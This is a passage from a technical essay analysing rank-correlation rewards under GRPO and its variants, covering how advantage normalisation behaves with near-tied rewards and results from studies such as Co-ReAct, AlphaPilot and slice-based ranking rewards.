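If all eight rewards are equal, their differences from the mean and their standard deviation are all zero. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the divisor, so the advantages are zero rather than undefined. The update then depends only on the drift penalty, whether the eight rubrics were all perfect or all useless.

With right-or-wrong rewards and independent outputs that succeed with probability p, this happens with probability

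p^G + (1 − p)^G

With a pairwise reward, a 90% success rate and groups of eight, all eight outputs succeed in 0.9⁸, or 43%, of groups, and those groups produce no update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated how often this would happen for 215,608 maths problems, using an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate over 64 attempts per problem. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17%, but the model had solved 11% of the problems either every time or never, so larger groups wouldn't help with those.

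A listwise reward can separate outputs that a pairwise reward treats alike, because it has 11 possible levels for a list of four. Suppose that, for a fairly good generator, each additional misordered pair makes a ranking one fifth as likely. This generator puts 89% of pairs in the right order and gets the whole list right 54% of the time. If its rubrics are independent, all eight rubrics in a group earn the same listwise reward in only 0.7% of groups, while a reward based on one randomly chosen pair would be the same for all eight in about 47%.

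The benefit shrinks as the generator improves. Once it gets the whole list right 90% of the time, at least 43% of groups consist of eight perfect rewards, just as with the pairwise reward. Groups with equal rewards are probably more common than this calculation suggests, because real rubrics for the same prompt aren't independent. Some candidate lists are so easy that almost any sensible rubric sorts them correctly.

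### When the rewards are almost the same

Suppose seven rubrics each swap two neighbours and earn a reward of 0.9, while the eighth gets the order right and earns 1.0. The mean is 0.9125 and the standard deviation is only 0.033, so the perfect rubric's advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. In the worked group, a perfect rubric got less than half that advantage, although the other rubrics were far worse.

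If one of eight rewards is higher and the other seven are equal, the highest gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, however small the gap. In a list of ten candidates, swapping two neighbours changes the reward by only 0.006, but a response that alone corrects the swap still gets an advantage of 2.65. This is useful if the corrected order reflects a better rubric, since only small corrections are left to learn late in training. If the change in order comes from an error by the evaluator or the judges, the update reinforces that error just as strongly.

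*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns of a similar problem with right-or-wrong rewards. It gives the example of a group with a 7–1 split, where dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages. Bay and Yearick's analysis gives the size of the effect. They prove that the reward's contribution to the update is the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average gradient for right answers and the average for wrong ones. With k right answers,

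σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

This multiplier is 0.5 for an even split of eight and 0.33 for a 7–1 split. Without the division, it would be σ², or 0.25 and 0.11. The lopsided group gets a smaller overall update in both cases, but the division raises that update from 44% to 66% of the even group's.

Ranking rewards can produce a much stronger effect. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33. Graded rewards can have a far lower one because they can be close together. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies reward differences by about 3.4 in the worked group, 30 in the group with seven rewards of 0.9, and 500 in the same situation with ten candidates.

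A single very low reward causes the opposite problem. Deng and colleagues give invalid lists a reward of −1. If that replaced the lowest reward in the example group, the mean would fall to 0.49 and the standard deviation would double to 0.60. The advantage of the output with a reward of 0.5 would rise from −0.42 to slightly above zero, and the best output's advantage would drop from +1.27 to +0.85. Most of the update would then discourage the invalid list, and less of it would separate good orders from mediocre ones.

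### How small terms take over

Many systems add small rewards for style or format. Kang and colleagues, for example, give rank agreement three quarters of the weight and split the rest between a reward for meeting criteria that each check one fact and a reward for following the required format. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can keep ranking from dominating the update, despite its larger weight.

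Suppose all eight rubrics rank the candidates equally well, but one scores slightly higher on style, which adds 0.015 to its total reward. That rubric gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it alone had ranked the candidates correctly. Style then determines the whole advantage, despite its small nominal weight.

As training succeeds, more groups should agree on the ranking, leaving no variation in the rank term. Late in training, a rising total reward may therefore come from neater wording rather than better discrimination, so it makes sense to plot the rank term separately and check how many groups still vary in it.

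### DAPO and Dr. GRPO

*DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, handles groups with equal rewards through dynamic sampling. The trainer samples extra prompts and discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong, until mixed groups fill the batch. DAPO also changes the clipping and the averaging over tokens, but it keeps the division by the standard deviation, so groups with almost equal rewards still get large advantages.

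For a ranking reward, the natural equivalent is to discard groups in which all the rank terms are equal. Filtering on the total reward wouldn't work, because small style differences would keep those groups in the batch. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes the overhead of the extra sampling, and rubrics also need evaluator calls. If the evaluator scores each candidate separately, it takes 32 calls to find out whether a group of eight rubrics is useful with four candidates.

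Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the advantage is r − μ. The table compares the highest advantage in four groups of eight.

| Group | With division (GRPO) | Without division (Dr. GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| The worked group | +1.27 | +0.375 |
| One reward of 1.0, seven of 0.9 | +2.65 | +0.088 |
| Equal ranking, one style bonus of 0.015 | +2.65 | +0.013 |
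| All rewards equal | 0 | 0 |

Removing the division by the group's standard deviation makes small differences in reward produce small updates, which addresses both near ties and the problem of style dominating the update. It doesn't help when all the rewards in a group are equal. The scale of the reward also matters again, because raw ρ produces advantages twice as large as (ρ + 1)/2, which is like doubling the learning rate.

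Dr. GRPO also removes the division by output length. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each output, so each token in a bad 400-token rubric gets half the penalty of a token in an equally bad 200-token rubric. Among bad outputs, this favours long ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy. The experiment removed both divisions together, and the shorter answers probably come from removing the division by length, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

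Bay and Yearick isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single adjustable success rate. After 150 steps, the prompts that started in the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Dynamic sampling was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. If GRPO and Dr. GRPO used the same learning rate, some of the gap comes from Dr. GRPO's smaller steps. The simulated rewards are also binary and noise-free, so the simulation can't show the harm from amplifying noise.

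Neither variant has displaced standard GRPO. Researchers still build on DAPO, as in *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), and *What Broke & Why* presents Dr. GRPO as a standard repair, but Kang and colleagues kept the division when they trained their rubric generator. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, compared all three methods on maths and logic problems with right-or-wrong rewards:

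| Model and task | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, maths | 53.4 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, logic | 12.5 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| 8 billion parameters, maths | 62.9 | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| 8 billion parameters, logic | 54.3 | 49.0 | 63.3 |

DAPO did best here, especially on logic, but in another of their experiments, with different maths training data, it scored 53.0 against GRPO's 54.3. Dropping the standard deviation made almost no difference on maths and hurt on logic. This is weak evidence about ranking rewards, which can be close but unequal, so that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies their differences much more. I would expect the case for Dr. GRPO to be stronger there, but settling it would take a direct comparison on a rank-correlation reward.

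### Ranking the outputs against one another

The methods GOPO, RLRR and RRC also combine rankings with GRPO, but they rank the sampled outputs themselves and derive each output's reward or advantage from its place in that ranking. They need only a way to tell which outputs are better. A rank-correlation reward depends on how well each sampled rubric orders a separate list of candidates, so it also needs a reference ranking of those candidates.

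Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, start from the scores of an ordinary reward model. Such models learn from pairs of responses, so Choi and colleagues trust the order of the scores more than the gaps between them. They sort the outputs by score and replace the usual advantage with

A = 2 − 4(k − 1)/(G − 1)

where k is the output's place. In a group of eight, the advantages run from +2 to −2 in equal steps of 0.57, whatever the original scores were.

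The GOPO experiments covered training models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on summarisation, chat and instruction following. On summarisation and chat, GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. With the largest model, GPT-5 preferred GOPO's summaries to GRPO's in 52% to 61% of comparisons, depending on the checkpoint and sampling temperature. For chat the range was 46% to 59%, so the advantage was less consistent.

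Some of GOPO's speed may come from larger updates. For groups of eight, the average squared advantage is 1.71 with GOPO and 1 with GRPO. Choi and colleagues connect the larger gradients to faster drift from the starting model. Running GRPO with a higher learning rate would show how much of the gain comes from using ranks.

GOPO would be a poor fit for rank-correlation rewards. Rho is already on a fixed scale, so there is less reason to distrust the gaps between rewards. Ties are also common with only 11 reward levels, and GOPO's formula gives every output a different rank. In the group with one reward of 1.0 and seven of 0.9, the seven tied rubrics would get advantages from +1.43 down to −2 in an arbitrary order.

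RLRR, the method of Niu and colleagues, has two versions. The "pure" version gives the best output a reward of 1, the worst 0, and the rest evenly spaced values in between. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages in a group of eight run from +1.53 to −1.53 in equal steps. GOPO's advantages are also evenly spaced, but over a wider range.

The "hybrid" version is for tasks with checkable answers. It gives a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, then adds a bonus of up to 0.1 based on the output's place in the ranking. If all eight answers are right, their rewards differ by no more than 0.1, but GRPO's division turns these differences into advantages from about +1.1 to −1.6. Niu and colleagues deliberately use this effect, which is the same one that lets style terms dominate. To avoid punishing right answers, they keep the advantage of a right answer at or above −0.001 and that of a wrong answer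 at or below +0.001.

On the maths benchmarks, the hybrid version scored 55.4 with the smaller model and 65.9 with the larger one, compared with 53.4 and 62.9 for GRPO. But an ablation on four benchmarks suggests that the quality of the ranking explains only part of the gain. GRPO averaged 36.3 and RLRR 38.0, while a random order that always put right answers before wrong ones still averaged 37.5.

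The limits on the advantages may explain why a random order works so well. In a group of eight right answers, those that happen to rank high become more likely, while the rest are barely penalised. Overall, this reinforces right answers in a group that GRPO would have ignored. The gain also depended on group size. RLRR led by 1.0 point with groups of eight, but the two methods tied at 55.4 with groups of 16, where fewer groups have equal rewards.

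Open-ended writing has no right answers to reinforce, so the ranking itself matters more. Converting two existing reward models' scores to ranks raised results on WritingBench from 72.9 to 73.6 and from 73.1 to 74.7. A better source of rankings helped far more. Using a model that Niu and colleagues had trained to rank several responses together raised the score to 81.3.

Wang and colleagues' method, RRC, uses a language model that compares two responses and explains which is better. RRC bases the reward on the number of wins instead of the usual measure, the probability the model assigns to its verdict, because that probability tends to be close to 0 or 1 after written reasoning. In one version, the model compares each output with every other output in its group. If the verdicts are consistent, eight outputs have 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, which again gives evenly spaced advantages.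 Neighbouring outputs are then always one win apart, however much they differ in quality, although Wang and colleagues say that the reward gaps reflect those differences.

In the other version, each output is compared with a fixed set of "anchor" responses written in advance. Two outputs can then have equal or very different numbers of wins, so the gaps can carry some information about quality. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the win rate on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, was 35.8% with the probability-based reward, 38.7% with comparisons inside the group and 39.4% with anchors. Taking a majority vote over eight verdicts per comparison raised the last figure to 41.3%.

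More computation doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. In a test with smaller reward models and an equal number of verdicts for each method, the probability-based reward reached at most 32.8%, compared with 36.4% for competition inside the group and 35.8% for anchors. However, anchors bring back the problem of equal rewards once every output in a group beats all of them, because the outputs then have the same number of wins and GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

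## What happened when generators were trained on rank correlation?

The Co-ReAct study, published in May 2026, applies the whole method to a working research agent. Kang and colleagues built on ReAct, in which a language model alternates between written reasoning and calls to tools such as a search engine. Such agents often repeat nearly identical searches, stop too early or rely on a few sources. To prevent this, the trained generator writes a rubric for the agent's next action before the agent chooses one.

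### Collecting the decisions

The training data start from 11,406 research questions used to train DR Tulu. At each step where the agent would call a tool, three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters each propose four next actions. Their sampling temperatures range from 0.1 to 1.0, since higher temperatures give more varied proposals. A program removes exact duplicates from the 12 proposals and picks four with varied wording. Using models of different sizes also adds variety, but it may leave differences in style that a generator could use as a shortcut.

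Judges then rank the four actions. The program carries out the top-ranked one, adds its result to the history and repeats the process. This produced 29,866 decision points, about 2.6 per question.

Every history in the training data therefore consists of actions that the judges ranked first. A deployed agent chooses its own actions, some of them bad, so the generator has to advise on wasted searches and dead ends that were rare in its training data. Many of these decisions also come later in the search, because the average Co-ReAct run has 7.4 steps with a rubric.

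### Three judges and a Borda count

The judges are all language models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5), though Kang and colleagues call their combined ranking an expert consensus. Each judge receives the four actions in random order under neutral labels and returns a complete ranking with reasons. Kang and colleagues asked for rankings rather than scores because a language model's scores are hard to compare across prompts. They kept only decision points where at least two judges returned a usable ranking.

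A Borda count combines the rankings by adding up each candidate's places across them and sorting the candidates by total, lowest first.

| Action | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 4 |

Two of the three judges put A first, but B wins because the third judge puts A last. If the third judge had completely reversed the others' list, the totals would have been 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the final order would have matched the majority's. So a Borda count gives some protection against an unusual judge, but one judge can still change the winner. Two candidates can also have equal totals, and the count then doesn't rank one above the other.

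The method fits well with a Spearman reward. Let sᵢ be candidate i's place in the combined ranking and Tᵢ its total from the judges. The squared rank differences between the combined ranking and all the judges' rankings add up to

constant − 2Σsᵢ·Tᵢ

This is smallest when the candidates with the largest totals get the largest place numbers, which is how the Borda count sorts them. If no totals are tied, the Borda order therefore has a higher average rho with the judges' rankings than any other order. In the example, the Borda order B, A, C, D has an average rho of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for the majority's order, A, B, C, D.

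### Training the generator

The generator starts as Qwen3-14B and writes eight rubrics for each decision point. Gemini 2.5 Pro is both the evaluator and one of the judges, so its preferences can affect both rankings that the reward compares.

The total reward is

0.75 × rank agreement + 0.15 × atomicity + 0.10 × format

Atomicity measures whether each criterion checks a single fact. The total drops to zero if more than 40% of a rubric's four-word sequences are repetitions, which stops the generator from padding a rubric with copies of the same criterion.

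With these weights, swapping two neighbours in a list of four lowers the reward by 0.075, while going from no atomicity to full atomicity raises it by 0.15, twice as much. A well-formatted rubric with fully atomic criteria that sorts at random gets 0.625 on average, and one that sorts perfectly but gets nothing for atomicity or format gets 0.75. Ranking has the most weight, but a generator can get a fair amount of reward by learning to write atomic, well-formatted criteria.

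Most of the compute goes to the evaluator, which runs 32 times per decision point, or about 1.9 million times over the two passes through the data. The judges need to produce at most 90,000 rankings, because the same reference ranking is reused for every rubric.

### How the agent uses a rubric

Before each tool call, the generator writes a rubric from the question and the history. The agent reads the rubric and proposes an action. A verifier, which is the same model as the agent, then checks the action against each criterion. The action goes ahead if the criteria it meets carry more than 60% of the rubric's weight. Otherwise, the agent gets the verifier's feedback and one chance to propose a different action.

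In the DepthCrafter rubric, opening the primary source has a weight of 0.5, so no action can pass without it. The verifier rejected the agent's first proposal, which was another academic search. The agent then opened the paper and learned that DepthCrafter is a fine-tuned version of an existing video model. The ordinary ReAct agent searched again instead and wrongly reported that DepthCrafter was trained from scratch.

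### Results on two benchmarks

Kang and colleagues tested the system on DeepResearchBench, which requires long reports with citations, and SQA-CS-V2, a set of scientific questions whose answers are graded on completeness, precision and citations. Gemini is the grader for both. Qwen3-235B writes the final answer for every method, so differences in score should come from the search.

They compared Co-ReAct with plain ReAct and four ways of spending extra computation on it:

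- Self-Refine has the agent criticise and revise its own steps.
- Best-of-N runs four complete searches and keeps the one that a scoring model prefers.
- Step-Back has the agent take a broader view of the question before each action.
- CRITIC runs another search after each action to check it.

| Method | 8B agent, DeepResearchBench | 8B agent, SQA-CS-V2 | 14B agent, DeepResearchBench | 14B agent, SQA-CS-V2 |
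|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 33.18 | 72.76 | 34.23 | 72.73 |
| Self-Refine | 33.71 | 74.18 | 34.24 | 74.22 |
| Best-of-N | 33.27 | 70.08 | 33.19 | 70.81 |
| Step-Back | 32.05 | 69.00 | 31.69 | 68.19 |
| CRITIC | 33.37 | 71.69 | 35.64 | 73.40 |
| Co-ReAct | 34.01 | 74.80 | 36.92 | 76.05 |

Co-ReAct has the highest average in all four columns, beating plain ReAct by 0.8 to 3.3 points and the best alternative by 0.3 to 1.8 points. The gains are larger with the 14-billion-parameter agent, perhaps because a stronger agent follows a rubric better.

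About 70% of that agent's gain on SQA-CS-V2 comes from one part of the score, the share of expected key points that the answer covers, which rose from 48.2 to 57.6. For the smaller agent, that share rose by only 1.9 points, and precision rose the most.

Co-ReAct also searches more. On SQA-CS-V2, the smaller agent's average number of tool calls rose from 5.2 to 6.5, and the number of sources it cited from 11.2 to 18.6. Finding more sources is partly the purpose of the rubrics, but it makes the benchmark scores harder to interpret. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that language-model graders tend to favour longer answers, and an answer with more sources may well be longer.

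### Which part of the system helped?

An ablation with the smaller agent on SQA-CS-V2 changes one part of the system at a time.

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 72.76 |
| Untrained generator, with verification | 72.44 |
| Pairwise training, with verification | 74.04 |
| Listwise training, without verification | 74.08 |
| Listwise training, with verification | 74.80 |

The untrained generator is the most useful control. With it, the agent gets the same extra text, checks and retries, but scores slightly lower than with no rubric at all. Training the generator raised the score by 2.36 points, so extra computation doesn't explain Co-ReAct's gain.

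It is less clear that better ranking explains the change. The training also rewarded atomicity and format, and an agent may find short criteria in a fixed format easier to follow, however they rank candidates. The ablation doesn't include a generator trained only on those two rewards, which would show how much they contribute.

Comparing pairwise with listwise training comes closer to isolating the effect of the ranking reward, assuming the other terms stayed the same. Pairwise training accounts for 1.60 of the 2.36 points, and the listwise reward adds 0.76. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to the richer signal in a full ranking.

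This gain of 0.76 may be within the noise. Kang and colleagues count 743 steps with a rubric on this benchmark, or 7.4 per question, which implies about 100 questions. With that many questions, the gain is at least two standard errors above zero only if the per-question difference between the two systems' scores has a standard deviation of 3.8 points or less. Scores for individual long answers probably vary more than that, and the table gives no error bars. The drop of 0.32 with an untrained generator may also be noise, though Kang and colleagues take it as evidence that bad rubrics mislead the agent.

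Even if the gain is real, it might only reflect faster learning, because a pairwise reward leaves more groups without a ranking signal. Training longer with the pairwise reward might produce the same gain.

### Are the rubrics "discriminative by construction"?

Kang and colleagues describe the learned rubrics as "discriminative by construction". The construction makes discrimination the main goal of training, but it doesn't show that the generator reached that goal. One test would be to compare the average rho of rubrics the generator writes for a few hundred held-out decision points before and after training. The paper reports neither this comparison nor a curve of the rank reward during training. All of its evidence comes from the quality of the agent's final answers.

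Final answers can improve even if ranking doesn't, because the deployed agent uses its rubrics first as instructions and never to rank anything. For example, "Open the primary source" can be good advice even when all four candidate actions do so and the criterion therefore can't distinguish them.

The verifier then passes or fails each action based on its rubric score rather than its rank. A rubric that correctly ranks four actions with scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 earns the full rank reward in training, but all four actions would fail verification. The same rubric may also produce different scores in use, because the verifier is a Qwen3 model with 8 or 14 billion parameters, while the evaluator in training was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

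The verifier rejected 159 of the 743 proposed actions, or 21.4%. Kang and colleagues call this well calibrated, but a rejection rate doesn't show that the rejected actions were the bad ones. The 0.72-point gain from adding verification is more relevant, though it is as uncertain as the listwise gain.

Still, good rankings and good advice should be related. The generator isn't given the candidates, so its rubric can rank them well only if it predicts what the judges will value in the next action. An agent could use the same prediction as advice. The improvement in final answers is therefore some indirect evidence that the rubrics also rank better.

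Kang and colleagues also gave the trained generator's rubrics to agents using Best-of-N, Step-Back and CRITIC, without the verifier. Scores rose on both benchmarks for all three methods, most for Step-Back and least for CRITIC, which already has its own way of checking actions. The rubrics are evidently useful outside their original system. But the experiment didn't test rubrics from an untrained generator, so it can't show that training on rankings made them useful.

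### Gemini's untrained rubrics

In another experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro served as the agent, answer writer, rubric generator and verifier, with only a prompt to guide its rubric writing. This setup scored 37.13 on DeepResearchBench, 4.4% more than plain ReAct with the same model. Step-Back was the only other method that improved on ReAct, by about half a percent. The trained generator raised the Qwen3 agents' scores on the same benchmark by 2.5% and 7.9%.

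So a rubric can help an agent even if its generator wasn't trained on rank correlation. Gemini may already write discriminative rubrics when prompted, in which case the training mostly brings a much smaller model up to that level. Or the gain may come from planning and checking each step, which a strong model can do well enough even if the rubrics don't rank alternatives correctly. The second explanation would weaken the case for the ranking reward. Qwen3-14B's untrained rubrics may have failed for either reason, because a weaker model may be worse at ranking, at giving advice, or at both.

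One could separate the two by giving Gemini's rubrics to the Qwen3 agents and measuring rho for both generators on the same decision points. If Gemini's rubrics were as useful as the trained generator's but ranked the actions worse, rank agreement would be a poor guide to usefulness. If they matched the trained generator's on both measures, the main benefit of training would be saving money. A 14-billion-parameter generator is much cheaper to run at every step than a frontier model, although the savings would first have to cover the cost of those 1.9 million evaluations.

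### Formulas that rank stocks

A formula can also rank candidates, and a program can calculate its scores exactly, which removes one source of error. *AlphaPilot* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write formulas that predict which stocks will have the highest returns. One simple formula gives the highest scores to the stocks whose prices fell most since the day before, on the theory that they will recover. The reference ranking orders the stocks by their actual returns.

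For each trading day, the model reads a description of the market and 20 example formulas, then proposes its own. A program tests the proposals on past data, reports the results and keeps a formula only if it improves the collection as a whole. In one run, the description suggested that rising stocks would keep rising. The first formulas based on this did badly, so the model switched to formulas that predicted reversals, and it ended with 14 formulas after four rounds. The program rejected several formulas that predicted well on their own because they made the collection worse. Similarly, a rubric criterion that separates candidates well may add nothing to the criteria already there.

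The reward depends on how well the final collection's combined scores predict returns over a later period. Let c be the average of two correlations, both computed after converting the combined scores to ranks. One is Spearman's rho, which traders call RankIC, and the other is the ordinary linear correlation between those ranks and the returns themselves. The reward is

max(0, 2/(1 + e^(−c/0.02)) − 1) × k

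where k rises from 0.5 to 1 as the number of useful formulas grows to ten. With k at 1, a correlation of 0.02 earns 0.46 and one of 0.06 earns 0.91. This scale suits stock prediction, where even good correlations are tiny. But every negative correlation earns zero, so if all eight collections in a GRPO group predict badly, the model can't learn which was least bad.

Jiang and colleagues tested the formulas on 153 trading days from July 2025 to March 2026, after the training period. The table gives the average daily RankIC for larger Chinese stocks (the CSI 300 index) and for mid-sized ones (the CSI 500).

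| Source of the formulas | CSI 300 | CSI 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | −0.013 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| The example formulas, with fitted weights | 0.036 | 0.019 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 0.060 | 0.062 |

Unlike Co-ReAct, this evaluation measures rank agreement directly on data from outside the training period. If stocks moved independently, the average RankIC of random scores for 300 stocks over this many days would have a standard error of about 0.005. Stocks tend to move together, so the true error is larger, but the gain is large enough that luck is unlikely to explain it. However, the gain comes from a single period of less than eight months, and the results for the untrained models come from single runs.

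Jiang and colleagues showed that GRPO with a correlation reward can produce formulas that are better at ranking. They didn't train a version with a different kind of reward, so their results don't show that rank correlation works better than, say, a reward based on trading profits.

The variant that ranked stocks best earned less than the full method. It selected formulas only for prediction, without regard to diversity or stability, and had a RankIC of 0.063 and a return of 34.4% on the CSI 300. In a matching run, the full method had a RankIC of 0.050 and a return of 48.6%. The difference in RankIC is about the size of the usual variation between runs, but the difference in returns is well beyond the usual variation. One likely reason is that the test portfolio buys only the top 20 stocks, while RankIC gives the same weight to mistakes at the top and bottom of the list.

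### Funds, and explanations of features

The fund-ranking model of Deng and colleagues shows how little a rank reward can achieve when the reference ranking is nearly unpredictable. Its average rho was 0.009 before training, 0.014 after supervised training and 0.018 after GRPO. The 95% confidence intervals over five runs overlap for supervised training and GRPO, and they don't account for variation from the choice of test weeks.

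With both the news and the date removed, the trained model still had a rho of 0.012. If these small correlations are more than noise, about two thirds of the agreement came from an order the model tended to produce regardless of the week's events. When Deng and colleagues repeated the training with 24 individual stocks, Kendall's tau stayed slightly below zero (−0.016 before GRPO and −0.012 after), and the share of invalid lists rose from 5% to 11%. By contrast, Anupam and colleagues saw large gains from a rank reward on their spatial tasks, where the image contains the answer.

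A rank reward would also suit written explanations of what happens inside a language model. Researchers often break a model's internal activity into features, each active for a particular kind of text. A good explanation of a feature should let a reader sort texts by how strongly they activate it. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write such explanations, but scored them without rank correlation. A second model writes several texts that fit an explanation, and the explanation's score is the highest activation among those texts. The generator then learns to favour higher-scoring explanations through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs instead of GRPO's groups.

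The explanations still became more discriminative by one measure, the gap between a feature's average activation on high-activation and low-activation samples. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the gap was 28.3, compared with 18.4 for the standard explanations the generator had first learned to imitate and 25.7 for explanations by GPT-5. Almost all of the improvement came from higher activations on the high-activation samples, because the average on the low-activation samples was below 1 for all three. The training signal doesn't penalise an explanation for being too broad, as long as one of its texts activates the feature strongly. A rank-correlation reward could penalise breadth if the candidate list also included texts that resemble the right ones but don't activate the feature.

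## Why does a ranking reward sometimes fail to improve the model?

Some models barely improve when trained on a ranking reward, often because of poor credit assignment. Credit assignment means working out which output, or part of an output, deserves the reward. When a generator writes a rubric, that rubric alone orders the whole candidate list, so the resulting rank correlation (rho) can be credited to it. If each output is a single score for a single prompt, the correlation depends on many outputs at once.

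### Coarse credit inside one output

GRPO gives every token in a rubric the same advantage, so the reward doesn't show which criteria helped. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this holds whenever the reward comes only at the end of an output.

*Rank-GRPO* measured how much this matters for a model that writes lists of 20 film recommendations. With one reward per list, a poor film in 18th place gets credit for the good films at the top. The alternative compares only films in the same position across different lists. In its most successful version, a film earns 1 if it is relevant and 0 otherwise, regardless of the rest of the list. The table gives NDCG@20 on the test set.

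| Model size | Supervised training only | Then GRPO, one reward per list | Then Rank-GRPO, one reward per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.070 | 0.095 | 0.108 |
| 1 billion | 0.082 | 0.110 | 0.115 |
| 3 billion | 0.084 | 0.117 | 0.128 |

The single reward still achieved 64% to 83% of the gain, so coarse credit assignment within an output weakened training but didn't stop it from working.

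### One correlation for many outputs

Sharing a reward between outputs can do more damage. Song and colleagues evaluated Qwen3-8B on sentence similarity, using Spearman's rho between its ratings and human ratings, multiplied by 100. The model scored 37.90 with a few examples in the prompt and no training, and 38.19 after reinforcement learning with only a batch-wide ranking reward.

One proposed explanation for why a ranking reward sometimes fails to improve the model is that the ranking task may be too complex for a model that hasn't yet learned the rating scale. Another is that a single reward for the whole batch is too coarse to show which ratings were good.

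GRPO makes the second problem worse because it compares outputs for the same prompt. If every output in the batch receives the same correlation, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Outputs for the same prompt have to belong to different rankings for the reward to provide any training signal.

Suppose a batch has 24 prompts with eight outputs each. One could rank the first outputs for all the prompts against each other, then the second outputs, and so on. This gives eight correlations, each used as the reward for 24 outputs. If the outputs are independent and about equally variable, each one accounts for only about 1/24 of the variation in its own reward. The rest is noise from the model's answers to the other 23 prompts. Averaging out that noise takes roughly 24 times as many samples as giving each output its own reward.

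### Ranking in slices

Song and colleagues use these same sets, which they call parallel slices, but they reward each output for its own distance from the correct rank:

1 − |rank error| / (N − 1)

where N is the number of prompts.

Here is a small example with four prompts and two outputs for each.

| Prompt | Human rating | Slice 1 score | Slice 1 rank | Slice 1 reward | Slice 2 score | Slice 2 rank | Slice 2 reward |
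|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2/3 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Rho is 0.8 for the first slice and 0.4 for the second. If each output received its slice's correlation as its reward, D's first output would get 0.8 and its second 0.4, even though the second matches the human rating and the first doesn't. Training would then push the model away from the right answer. With slice rewards, the second output gets the higher reward.

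A's score can still affect B's reward. Both outputs for B give the correct rating of 4, but the second earns only 2/3 because the low score for A moved B up to first place. If this were the only reward, GRPO would turn the gap into advantages of +1 and −1, even though the two ratings are identical. These errors should mostly cancel out over many batches, and Song and colleagues also keep a pointwise term, which rewards both ratings equally.

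The slice reward measures how far one item is from its correct place. Its average over a slice is a rescaled version of Spearman's footrule, which adds up the absolute rank differences, whereas rho uses their squares. An error of ten places therefore lowers the reward ten times as much as an error of one place, compared with 100 times under rho. The slice reward is also more lenient than rho. In a slice of 24, a random order gets 0.65 on average, and even a complete reversal gets 0.48, because items that belong in the middle can't end up very far from their correct places. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the leniency itself does no harm.

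### What the two stages achieved

Song and colleagues train in two stages. The first uses a pointwise reward and a bonus for correctly rating the two sentences as similar or dissimilar, which discourages safe ratings in the middle of the scale. The second combines the pointwise reward, the slice reward and a pairwise reward that compares the model's ratings of the same two sentences under two conditions.

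| Training of Qwen3-8B | Spearman's rho × 100 |
|---|---|
| None, with examples in the prompt | 37.90 |
| Batch-wide listwise reward only | 38.19 |
| Supervised training | 40.42 |
| First stage | 44.77 |
| First stage without the bonus | 44.19 |
| Both stages | 48.18 |
| Both stages, no slice reward | 46.71 |
| Both stages, no pairwise reward | 47.60 |

The first stage provides two thirds of the total gain, although it has no ranking reward. This makes sense because the ranking compares ratings from different prompts. The model can order these ratings reliably only if it uses the scale the same way for every prompt, and a pointwise reward trains it to do that.

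The second stage adds 3.41 points with the slice reward and 1.94 without it, so the slice reward accounts for 1.47 points. Song and colleagues tried six other sets of weights for the three rewards, and the scores ranged from 47.30 to 47.83. Removing the slice reward brings the score clearly below that range, but removing the pairwise reward leaves it within the range, so the pairwise reward's contribution is uncertain.

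The method also worked on translation quality, where the model rates English-to-Chinese translations from 0 to 100. Supervised training reached 50.90, the pointwise stage 51.72 and the full method 54.33, this time without the bonus or the pairwise reward. The linear correlation with human scores was 51.09 for both supervised training and the full method, so the method improved the order of the ratings but not their spacing. Some of the second stage's gain may come from longer training, since the comparison doesn't include a model that continued training with the pointwise reward.

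### Was the problem the shared reward or the weak start?

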